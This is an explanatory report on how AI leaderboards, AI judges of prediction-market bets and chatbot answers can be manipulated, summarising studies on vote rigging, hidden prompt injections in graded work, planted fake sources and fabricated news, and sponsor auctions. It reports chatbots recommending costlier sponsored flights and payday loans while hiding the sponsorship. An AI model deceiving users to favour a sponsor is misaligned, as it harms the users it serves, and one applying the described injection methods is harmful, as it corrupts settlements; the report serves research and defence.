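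A rule that discounts repeated questions looks stronger. Huang and colleagues estimate that training a classifier for each new question costs about $2.20, which would come to $99,000 for 45,000 interactions. But the attacker may not need to retrain, since Min and colleagues built a classifier that picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on questions it had not seen in training. Errors do weaken an attack. When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the battles, the gain from 20,000 votes fell from about ten places to between four and six.

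Arena can also look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this detected attackers who voted at random in battles without the target model, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those battles. The researchers then tried publishing a slightly scrambled ranking, so that anyone who followed it would make recognisable mistakes. More scrambling caught more attackers but made the ranking less accurate for honest readers. A leaderboard that settles bets could hardly use this defence, because random noise could decide who gets paid.

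Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for a model that was a clear underdog based on past results. When the filter removed every win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, their attack still raised its target model six or seven places, down from about ten. The filter also removes honest votes. If one model normally beats another 75% of the time, a quarter of honest voters prefer the weaker one, and deleting their votes makes the stronger model look better than it is.

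None of this stops people who vote honestly on carefully chosen questions, since each vote is a true preference. Fleisig and colleagues knew of no existing protection against that tactic, or against a developer entering copies of other models. To counter biased questions, they propose sorting questions into groups and giving each group equal weight. To counter copies, they tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. A change of one place may decide a bet on first place, so the formula offers little protection for such bets.

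Huang and colleagues concede that no defence would stop a rich attacker who hired enough real people to vote. Defences can still protect a market by making an attack cost more than a given bet could return. Whether Arena's defences do this depends on the price of an account that passes its checks and on how many actions each account gets before the site blocks it.

### From simulations to the live site

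The vote-rigging studies did not cast fake votes in Arena's public ranking, to avoid corrupting it, so their main simulations count votes that the real site might have deleted. Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. Members of Arena's team co-wrote Huang and colleagues' paper and supplied the simulation software, so they were well placed to know about attacks the site had caught, but they couldn't have known about any it had missed. Arena's statement also dates from January 2025, before betting on AI had grown to its present size.

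Min and colleagues tested one part of the attack on answers they collected from three models through Arena itself. Their classifier correctly identified the model for 22 to 30 of every 30 answers. Hiding the models' names is therefore weak protection, at least for models the attacker has studied. It remains unknown how many fake votes would get past the site's other checks.

The old records are also much smaller than today's leaderboard. Arena's text ranking now has more than 5 million votes, and Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data. If that holds, moving a model two or three places, which took 2,000 votes in their sample, would take about 100,000 on the live text ranking. Smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the sample and would be easier to move.

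Arena (2026) says in its leaderboard policy, updated on April 30, that it may show new and leading models more often than others. This makes those models easier for an attacker to find, but it also brings more honest votes that the attacker must outweigh. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it is listed, and typically gets more. A newly listed model near the top may therefore be easier to move than an established one.

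Simulations also leave out other attackers. A market has traders on both sides, and if supporters of two rival models both cast fake votes, some of the effect cancels out. Simulations also cannot show how soon new votes reach the public page, and votes that appear after the ranking is checked to settle the market do not affect the result.

### Private versions and Arena's response

Developers can influence their rank without fake votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only their preferred version's score. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, Meta tested at least 27 versions between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 and Amazon 7.

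The advantage comes partly from luck, because votes measure a model's quality imprecisely. If a company enters several equally good versions, one of them will probably score too high. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. They also entered private versions on the live site and found that identical or nearly identical models could gain an advantage this way.

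A gain of 100 points probably requires real differences between the versions as well as luck. If ten identical models each receive 1,000 votes against equal opponents, the best score will be about 17 points too high on average, by a rough calculation. Selecting for real differences is harder to object to, because a company that tests ten versions and releases the one people like best has arguably made a better product. The objection is stronger if only some companies can test many versions, or if the version on the leaderboard is not the one the public receives.

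The second problem arose with Llama 4, when an experimental version reached second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public release. The released version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen and scored much lower. Meta later acknowledged that it had optimised the experimental version for the leaderboard.

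LMArena disputed the study's claims. Its current rules still allow private testing, and all developers may test multiple versions, subject to the system's capacity. LMArena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after release. New votes remove the benefit of a lucky score, but a developer can still benefit from picking a version that voters really prefer. A company that lists a model shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and LMArena removes the model if they differ.

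These rules meet only some of the researchers' demands. According to The Decoder, they wanted Arena to keep every tested version visible, limit how many versions a company can submit at once, and give clear reasons for each removal. Arena keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles, but it removes privately tested versions and gives their results only to the developer. The developer's employees gain more inside knowledge from those results, and the developer has more control over timing because it can list a model up to two weeks before release.

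Arena also earns money from companies it ranks. In its January funding announcement, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with and said its revenue comes from paid evaluations for AI labs and other businesses. It had raised $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation. By October it had raised another $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, and it said its annualized revenue was $100 million in June, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

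That income can pay for better defences, and Arena's business would suffer if people stopped believing its rankings. The income also gives Arena a reason to avoid upsetting large customers, for instance when deciding whether a released model matches the one it tested. There is no public evidence that payments have changed a ranking. Arena publishes its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation, but they can't fully check which votes it removed or why.

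### Leaderboards with fixed tests

A leaderboard with a fixed set of questions has no votes to rig, but the questions may leak into a model's training data. On a test of 200 equally weighted questions, a model that memorises the answers to five it would otherwise have got wrong gains 2.5 percentage points, slightly more than Anthropic's lead on LiveBench in late August.

Developers can also train a model for the type of question on a test without seeing the questions themselves. This is harder to call cheating, since practice on coding problems may improve coding in general, but it misleads readers when the score rises and performance elsewhere doesn't. Arena has the same problem even though its questions change. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular there. In an experiment that The Decoder describes, a model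 trained on more Arena data ranked higher there but did slightly worse on other tests.

As with LiveBench, a trader who wants to manipulate a fixed test needs help from a developer or someone who runs the test. Retraining a model also takes longer than casting votes, so a last-minute attack is less practical.

If the questions are public, anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, but any developer can also train on them. Keeping the questions secret reduces that risk, but traders then have to trust the organisation that wrote the questions and marked the answers.

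## Tests of AI models as judges of bets and contracts

An AI judge can answer most questions correctly and still be easy to fool. Gensyn illustrates the opposite case with a potato, which has no information about the weather but whose answer no trader can influence. Some researchers have measured how often AI judges are right when nobody interferes, and others have measured how often planted text changes a model's answer. A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence that a model would do well on the other.

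### Accuracy without interference

Kota tested DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a small OpenAI model on 1,189 questions from Kalshi markets that closed in or after May 2025, a date chosen to fall after the models' training data ended. Kota calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text and GPT-4o in its tables. For each question, a search engine retrieved up to ten documents published no later than a day after the market's settlement date. Every model read the same documents, answered yes or no, and stated its confidence. An answer counted as correct if it matched Kalshi's settlement.

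| Judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Panel, simple majority | 82.93% |
| Panel, votes weighted by stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Panel that discussed its answers | 76.11% |

Answering "no" every time would have scored 59%. The best panel did much better but still got one question in six wrong, and it beat DeepSeek by only 12 questions, which may be luck. If a judge with that error rate were equally likely to be wrong whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no", a $1 contract on something that had certainly happened would be worth only about 83 cents before settlement.

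Accuracy varied widely by subject. The weighted panel got 92.9% of sports questions and 91.3% of election questions right, but only 66.1% on cryptocurrency and 58.0% on companies. One contract asked whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but the documents retrieved were forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models treated the lack of a later report as grounds for "no". Kota gives four examples of errors that did not involve discussion, and in each the models wrongly ruled "no". Four chosen examples don't establish a general tendency, but if there is one, a trader who knows about it could profit by betting on "no" for poorly reported events, without tampering with anything.

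In the panel that discussed its answers, each model read the other two models' reasoning and could then change its answer. The paper reports that the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. Yet each model scored about five to eight points lower than it did alone. Most of that gap must have existed before the models saw each other's arguments, perhaps because the discussion runs used different prompts. Kota attributes the low score to confident, mistaken models persuading the others, but these counts suggest another cause. The experiment gives no reason to add discussion, but it is only weak evidence that discussion does much harm.

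Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports a higher figure: a system built on GPT-4o settled 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket outcomes correctly, with 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. Chainlink sells oracle services and ran the test itself. It used only markets with more than $100,000 in trading volume, which probably get more press coverage than most. Kota also points out that Chainlink did not screen out events the model might have learned about in training. In both tests, AI judges did well when an official result was easy to find. Chainlink's system did poorly on questions that required counting or ordering events, such as whether Elon Musk had posted about Dogecoin more than three times in March.

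Platforms most need a judge when traders dispute an outcome. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five models to judge each of 259 disputed Polymarket markets three times and took each model's majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final outcome in 89.6% of cases, while a search version of GPT-4o agreed in 71.4%. These figures measure agreement with UMA's outcomes, which can be wrong. UMA's voters wrongly settled a market on Ukraine's minerals deal as "yes", so a model that correctly answered "no" would count as wrong.

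Many disputes are also easier to resolve than they sound. Liu, Yang and colleagues found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because someone had proposed an outcome too early. Wen and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which a single dispute is followed by a proposal that stands, so some of their 259 outcomes may never have reached a vote.

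Some models also gave different answers to the same question. GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times in only 64% of disputes, compared with 96% for Alibaba's Qwen Max. If a contract relied on a single run of GPT-4o, the payout could depend on chance, and a losing party would have a strong incentive to request another run if the contract allowed it.

### Why panels fail together

A panel corrects mistakes only if its members make different ones. If three judges are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

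p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p at 82%, this comes to about 91%. Kota's panel reached only 83% because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with about 19% if their errors had been unrelated.

One reason is that the models read the same documents. Kota did this deliberately to compare how well they reasoned, but it meant that a missing report misled all three. Judges that search separately might avoid some of these errors, although they would often find the same news stories. Training is another likely reason. Chainlink warns that models increasingly share training data and so may share biases, and it doubts that combining their answers is enough to correct this. DeepSeek and Llama, the two models that anyone can download, had the most closely matched errors in Kota's test.

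Disagreement between models is still a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. Kota's panel was right 88.3% of the time when all three models agreed and 57.8% of the time when they split. If the panel settled only questions on which the models agreed with high confidence, it would be right on 97.87% of those and pass 52.6% of all questions to people. Kota set the "high confidence" threshold at the median for the same 1,189 questions, so accuracy on new questions could be lower. UMA has a bot that can also decline to rule, by answering "too early" when there is too little evidence. It costs about half a cent per question. Kota gives its accuracy as about 90% in one passage and 78% in another.

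Passing doubtful questions to people works less well against an attacker. False evidence that leads all three models to the same wrong answer also removes the disagreement that would have brought in a human. Nobody tried to deceive the panel in Kota's test, so the 97.87% figure applies only to errors that arise without an attacker.

### Hidden instructions

Someone with a stake in the verdict, such as a worker whose pay depends on the score, often writes part of what an AI judge reads. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers have already hidden instructions in their manuscripts to get favourable AI peer reviews, and tests the same trick on AI graders.

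In one experiment, models graded 72 student papers and 72 research papers from 0 to 10, with and without a hidden instruction to award full marks, for a total of about 40,000 gradings. Across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the instruction raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the other two, with scores rising by more than 10 points on the longer research papers when the instruction came at the beginning or in the middle. The instruction raised scores from the older and smaller GPT-4o mini by nearly 20 points on average. An extra quarter of a mark hardly matters if pay rises smoothly with the score, but if pay depends on reaching a pass mark, it could decide the whole payment for work just below that mark.

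The leading models mostly resisted hidden instructions but mentioned them in only 1.4% of trials. A judge's written explanation is therefore a poor way to detect attempted cheating. To catch failed attempts, a platform would have to search the submissions for hidden instructions.

Wanjura and colleagues used only simple instructions. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) compared simple and more elaborate attacks on two AI judges that chose between competing answers. A simple instruction changed about 5% of verdicts. JudgeDeceiver, a method designed to manipulate AI judges, changed 22.8% of one judge's verdicts and 24.1% of the other's.

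Filters stop some of these attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) tested a filter for statistically unusual text, a filter for embedded instructions and an ordinary content moderation system. Every type of attack got past each of them at least 32% of the time. With all three combined, 18.5% of the simplest attacks still got through, as did 42.1% of those that used a search to find wording the defences would miss. An attack that gets past the filters may still fail to change the verdict, so the success rate would be lower than these figures. A platform would also need to know how many honest submissions the filters wrongly block.

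*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) helps explain why filters miss so much. Filters recognise injected commands by their wording, so they don't catch attacks that work through misleading context. The study's remedy is to compare the verdicts of several models, but Kota's results suggest that text that misleads one model will often mislead the others. The study also found that attacks were considerably more effective in the judge's standing instructions than in the material it was judging, which gives whoever writes or hosts the judge's prompt more power than a party who can only submit evidence.

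### Planted evidence

False evidence can mislead AI models that resist hidden instructions. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 13 models that searched the web before answering. Instructions hidden in a web page succeeded in only 0.3% of cases. Three fake sources that cited one another succeeded in 37.2%: an official-looking page, a review that cited it, and a forum post that cited both. The models also saw at least seven genuine search results, so the evidence conflicted. They were recommending products and services rather than ruling on contracts, but a judge that searches the web has the same weakness.

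The choice of model mattered most. Across all types of attack, the success rate was 0.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% on GPT-5.4 mini and 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. On Gemini 3 Flash, attacks using fake sources that seemed independent succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Adding copies of a single source barely raised the success rate. A contract that requires two or three reports before it pays therefore gains little protection unless someone checks that the reports are independent.

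A prompt that told models to question sources and compare them reduced the success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7. Too much suspicion also causes errors, since a judge that rejects genuine evidence can pay the wrong side. In a smaller test on add-ons for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every fake, but it also dismissed a real agent program or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases where nobody had planted anything.

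Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested conditions closer to those of a prediction market. They had three forecasting systems use a collection of 17.4 million news articles to estimate probabilities for 500 questions with known answers, two-thirds of them from Polymarket. They then added fabricated articles to the collection. Among one system's forecasts that started on the opposite side of 50% from the outcome the fabricated articles supported, a single false article per question moved 56% across the line, and ten moved 89%. Five false reports about the cryptocurrency company Tether raised one forecast of its insolvency in 2025 from 15% to 95%.

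The false claims caused only part of this movement. Five balanced articles on the same topics moved 30% of forecasts across the line towards "yes", while five false ones moved 74%. Attributing the false articles to a major news agency or to an obscure website made no difference. A system that read fewer, more relevant articles was slightly easier to mislead, because it rated the false articles as more relevant than most genuine ones, so they made up more of what it read.

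Lu and Zhang then tried three defences against articles pushing towards "yes". Each worked until the attacker adapted.

| Defence | False articles per question | Forecasts moved across 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 74% |
| Approved publishers only | 5, from unknown publishers | 14% |
| Approved publishers only | 5, falsely labelled as approved | 77% |
| Separate forecast from each article, then the median | 1 | 18% |
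| Separate forecast from each article, then the median | 5 | 52% |
| Filter for typical AI-written text | 5, ordinary | none got through |
| Filter for typical AI-written text | 5, generated to look less typical | 67% |

The 14% and 18% figures are close to what the systems produced by chance from one run to the next. A list of approved publishers can therefore work well if software verifies where an article came from instead of relying on the article's label. Taking the median of separate forecasts works only while false articles are a minority.

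The rates in this experiment are probably higher than they would be for a good AI judge. The models were small, and even without false articles their forecasts were less accurate than giving every question a 15% chance of "yes", which was the share of questions that ended that way. Settlement is also harder to distort than forecasting when a false report can be checked against an official result. There may be no official result for a contract on whether two governments reached a private understanding.

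*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that an oracle can show that a report came from a particular website but not that the report is true. The unauthorised edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map would have passed a check of origin. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) similarly concludes that AI judges can compare and filter sources but still depend on information they cannot verify.

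An interested party can also mislead a judge by submitting true evidence selectively. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market that settles based on evidence its traders submit, and gives mathematical limits on how much a trader can expect to sway the result by withholding evidence. Those limits come from a model of how traders behave, so they would still need testing with real traders.

### Self-preference and superficial features

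AI judges can favour text for reasons unrelated to its merits. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes a bias in which the order of two answers affects which one wins. A party who controls the order of submissions could exploit this. A platform can detect the bias by running each comparison in both orders, and can treat a changed verdict as a tie. Appearance can matter too. In the web search experiment, a single fake page with an official-looking address and invented credentials succeeded in 14.2% of cases on average.

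Chen and colleagues also had models rate the credibility of their own answers on a scale from 0 to 1. When fake sources had changed the answers, the models rated them 0.609 on average, while an outside model rated the same answers 0.297. When the attack had failed, the gap was only 0.049. Preference for their own writing may explain part of the difference. But the models misled by fake sources were mostly the weaker ones, and they may be poor at spotting a bad answer whoever wrote it. To separate the two explanations, each model would have to rate another weak model's answers as well as its own.

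Under either explanation, a model asked to review its own ruling on appeal is likely to miss its original mistake. If self-preference is real, a worker whose pay depends on an AI judge's score could also earn more by having the same model write the work.

### Slower routes

Someone who controls the judge could replace the model after trading begins. Andrew Hall, writing for a16z crypto, proposed keeping a dated record of the model, but this shows only what the operator promised to run. Allen and colleagues write that it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program while running, or being suspected of running, another, though they give no figures. Special hardware or cryptographic proofs can confirm which program produced an answer.

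The tests above give some idea of how much substituting one model for another could matter, even when both come from the same company. GPT-4o agreed with UMA in 78.4% of the disputed markets, while its search version agreed in 71.4%. Fake sources never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 12.5% of the time against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An operator could therefore make a judge much easier to fool without changing the prompt or the evidence. This could happen without any intent to harm, because a company may replace a model to save money or because the developer has withdrawn the old version.

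Poisoning training data would work more slowly. An attacker would publish false or slanted text in the hope that a developer trains a model on it and the model later favours a particular answer. The attacker would have to do this before training ends, and so before anyone could name that model in a contract. The method is therefore poorly suited to a bet on next month's news, and better suited to a broader aim such as making a model more favourable to one company across many future contracts.

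The two experiments with planted articles don't measure this risk, because the models read the false text just before answering and their training was unchanged. A few articles can dominate ten search results but would be a tiny part of a training set. However, a bias acquired in training would be harder to trace, because no document in the evidence would reveal it.

### From the laboratory to a trader with a deadline

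Some of the experiments make the attacker's job too easy. Chen and colleagues placed their fake pages in the search results, and Lu and Zhang put their articles straight into the news collection. A real trader would have to get search engines to find and rank the pages before the contract settles, which takes time and may fail. The trader would also face opponents with money on the other side and good reason to expose a false report or challenge the ruling, and none of the experiments included them. Developers have also released newer models since most of these tests, and among the models tested, the newer ones usually resisted simple attacks better.

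In other ways, the experiments underestimate what a real trader could do. Researchers report averages over many questions, while a trader can pick a contract with vague wording and little press coverage. The trader can also test attacks privately if the model and prompt are public. And someone with a large position can justify more effort than a researcher who tests one standard attack on hundreds of cases.

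An attack can also be profitable with a low success rate. Once the true outcome is clear, contracts on the losing side trade for almost nothing. Liu and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy these contracts and then force a wrong settlement. Suppose a trader buys 50,000 of them at 1 cent each and spends $1,000 on the attack. The total cost is $1,500 and a wrong ruling pays $50,000, so the trader breaks even on average if the attack has a 3% chance of success. With the simple instructions, which changed about 5% of verdicts, the expected profit would be about $1,000.

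That calculation assumes enough people are willing to sell at 1 cent and that nobody overturns the ruling. A sudden purchase of 50,000 apparently worthless contracts would be a warning sign, and an exchange could send the ruling to a human reviewer before paying anyone. Researchers could measure how well that works by giving attackers a budget, a deadline and a free choice of contract, and paying other people to stop them.

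## Paid influence over chatbot answers

Money can influence a chatbot's answers through web text written for the chatbot to read, payments to its operator, or a prompt stating that the model has a stake of its own. Researchers have tested versions of all three, mostly in simulated shops with made-up sponsors.

### Web text written for chatbots

Companies have long written web pages to rank high in search results. Doing the same for chatbots is called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Sellers may use it honestly to make a good product easier to find, but some may invent reviews. Such deception often worked in Chen and colleagues' web search experiments with fake sources.

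*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much such text is worth to a seller, which a success rate doesn't show. The method applies to AI shopping agents, which compare and buy products on a user's behalf. An agent chooses between two products, one of which carries a marketing cue. The researchers raise that product's price until the agent picks it only half the time, and they balance the order of the products so that neither gains from its position. The extra price at that point is the cue's value.

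Suppose two identical kettles cost $20, and one has "customers' favourite" in its description. If an agent still picks that kettle half the time at $23, the phrase is worth $3, or 15% of the price. A seller that makes 10,000 sales a month through such agents could collect an extra $30,000 a month without selling fewer kettles than its rival. K, the cost of the attack, is close to zero unless someone punishes false claims, because the seller only has to write the phrase.

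The measurement can mislead if the agent has a habit unrelated to the phrase or the price. An agent that always picks the first product would choose the kettle with the phrase half the time at any price, because that kettle comes first in half of the trials. It would look indifferent between the two products even though it had ignored both the phrase and the price. The paper gives a similar warning about AI judges that choose between answers.

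Some of the text that influences an agent comes from the platform rather than the seller. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites experiments by Allouah and colleagues in which shopping agents responded differently to "sponsored" labels than to endorsements by the platform. A platform's endorsements would therefore be worth buying, even if the platform never changed the agent's instructions.

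### Auctioning the next word

The operator of a chatbot could also sell influence over the text itself. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) describes an auction for this. The auction is meant for space set aside for commercial content, such as a joint advertisement for an airline and a hotel, not for a chatbot's ordinary answers.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In the auction, each advertiser brings its own language model and a bid. The auction then works as follows:

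1. Each advertiser's model gives its preferred probabilities for the next token.
2. The auction averages these probabilities, giving each advertiser a weight in proportion to its bid.
3. The software draws a token from the average and calculates what each advertiser owes.
4. The new token joins the text, and the process repeats until the text is complete.

With two advertisers who bid b₁ and b₂, and whose models give a word the probabilities p₁ and p₂, the word's chance of appearing is

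q = (b₁p₁ + b₂p₂) / (b₁ + b₂)

Suppose the next word can only be "fly" or "stay". The airline's model gives "fly" a probability of 90%, and the resort's model gives it 20%. The resort bids 1 cent.

| Airline's bid | Chance of "fly" | Chance of "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 20% | 80% |
| 1 cent | 55% | 45% |
| 3 cents | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| 9 cents | 83% | 17% |

Each increase in the airline's bid moves the result closer to the 90% it wants, but never past 90%. Dütting and colleagues call a rule with this property monotone. They show that two modest requirements for an auction lead to this property. An advertiser should pay more exactly when the result is closer to what it wants, and whether a higher bid helps an advertiser should not depend on what the others bid.

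Dütting and colleagues also tried averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, but this method is not monotone. In their example, two advertisers both want a certain word to appear half the time but disagree about the other words. With equal bids, the shared word appears 56% of the time, although it would appear 50% of the time if either advertiser bid nothing. Raising a bid from zero can therefore take an advertiser further from what it wants for that word.

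#### What the winner pays

In a second-price auction for a single item, the highest bidder wins but pays only the lowest bid that would still have won. Bidders have no reason to bid less than the item is worth to them, because a lower bid can lose the auction but can't reduce the price. The monotone rule allows a similar payment for words.

In the example, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "stay" if the number is below the chance of "stay" and "fly" otherwise. The airline bids 3 cents, so the chance of "stay" is 0.275.

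- If the number is 0.9, the word is "fly" and would have been "fly" even if the airline had bid nothing. The airline pays nothing.
- If the number is 0.45, the word is "fly", but it would have been "stay" if the airline had bid less than 1 cent. The airline pays 1 cent.
- If the number is 0.2, the word is "stay" despite the bid, and the airline pays nothing.

The airline pays an average of about 0.45 cents per word over all possible draws. If getting "fly" instead of "stay" is worth 3 cents to the airline, its best bid is 3 cents. A higher bid would only add cases where the price is above 3 cents, and a lower bid would miss some where the price is below that.

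This protects the auction from false bids but not from false models, since Dütting and colleagues assume that the auctioneer knows each advertiser's model. They argue that an advertiser couldn't usefully misstate its preferences word by word, because nobody understands language models well enough to predict the effect on the finished text. But an advertiser could instead exaggerate the preferences of its whole model, which seems easier than planning individual words. In the two-word example, the airline could submit a model that always chooses "fly". At the same bid of 3 cents, the chance of "fly" would rise from 72.5% to 80%, closer to the 90% the airline wants, while its average payment would rise only to about 0.51 cents.

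#### Why honest bids don't protect the reader

The reader submits no bid, and the formula doesn't account for whether a word is true. Suppose the text so far is "These tickets are" and the next word can be "refundable" or "final". The tickets are final, but one advertiser wants "refundable" to appear with a probability of 90% and the other wants 80%. A weighted average of the two can't be lower than 80%, so the false word will appear at least 80% of the time whatever the advertisers bid. This can happen even when every bid is honest and the payments are exactly as the theory requires.

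A language model that writes advertisements can make up offers. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models (Extended Abstract)*, by Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, includes sample texts from an auction in which one model wrote on behalf of a fictional airline and a fictional resort. The prompts mentioned only a flight to Hawaii and a holiday at the resort, but some of the advertisements offered 20% off all flights, a week's stay for $1,000, or a fourth night free. A real company would have had to honour or withdraw those offers.

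Other designs make it easier to check the text. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) points out that bidding on every token requires a lot of communication, and describes a version in which advertisers bid on the finished output. An operator could then reject a false claim before anyone saw it. Another approach requires a sponsored answer to stay close in meaning to the model's unsponsored answer. *Selective Elicitation* notes that this closeness is not evidence that the user benefits. If the unsponsored answer recommended a poor product, a sponsored answer that kept its meaning would recommend it too.

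### Models with instructions to favour a sponsor

An operator can sell influence without an auction by writing the sponsor's name into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models this way in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. Each model played a travel assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines, and its instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour them. When the user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar unsponsored one at little more than half the price.

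Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1%) than to users who seemed poor (48.6%). Even when the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average.

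Wu and colleagues also set the commission at 1%, 10% or 20% of the price and varied the user's wealth between $400 and $200,000. Most models took account of how much the extra cost would matter to the user, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission, perhaps because many already recommended the sponsored flight so often that there was little room for an increase. If this holds more generally, a sponsor buys influence mainly by getting into the model's instructions, and a higher commission adds little.

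In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on brought up a sponsored alternative more than 90% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The models gave no detectably false information about prices, durations or stopovers, but when they mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to make the sponsorship clear in 65% of cases on average. Claude 4.5 Opus favoured sponsors less than most models, yet it left out the sponsorship in at least 95% of its answers that mentioned a sponsored flight.

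An AI judge, GPT-4o, classified those answers. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) found in *Just Ask for a Table* that such figures depend heavily on the judge's setup. When they first repeated the experiment, they measured concealment at 3%, compared with about 96% in the original. Their judge had read the model's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as telling the user. In another early run, the judge used up its word limit before giving a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%.

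After correcting these errors, Maier and colleagues broadly confirmed the main result on ten downloadable models and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. GPT-4o did so 45% of the time, well below the roughly 71% they calculated from the original paper. They suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. If so, tests of commercial chatbots can go out of date without notice.

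The most harmful recommendations came when the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and the user described money troubles. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the downloadable models did so in 95.8% of theirs. These figures come from a keyword search, so they include a few answers that mentioned a lender to warn against it. Such cases made up less than 2% of the 30 answers that the researchers checked by hand. In Wu and colleagues' test, the newer GPT-5.1 recommended payday loans 71% of the time.

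These experiments show how models behave if an operator decides to favour a sponsor, but they are not evidence that any operator has done so. Quality tests might not reveal such favouritism. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a model to serve advertisements lowered its scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%.

Operators and users can both try to reduce favouritism towards sponsors, with mixed results. Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest. Many then favoured the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Maier and colleagues had the user ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. This reduced sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% on the downloadable models and from 53.0% to zero on the two OpenAI models. The table probably helps because it shows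 both prices to the model and the user. It would help less if the operator left the cheaper flight out of the model's data, and a table comparing payday lenders would not warn users against payday loans in general.

### What chatbot companies promise

OpenAI began its ad pilot in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. The company said it would label ads and show them separately from answers. Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans* adds that OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's earlier chats, and that the more expensive plans still have no ads.

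In October, OpenAI described how ChatGPT selects advertisements. A language model reads the conversation to work out what the user wants, and an auction then helps decide which advertisement to show (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). The advertising system runs separately from the one that writes the reply, so a fault in it doesn't delay the answer, according to EconoTimes (2026, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*). OpenAI therefore says it auctions the space beside an answer, whereas the design by Dütting and colleagues would auction the words in it.

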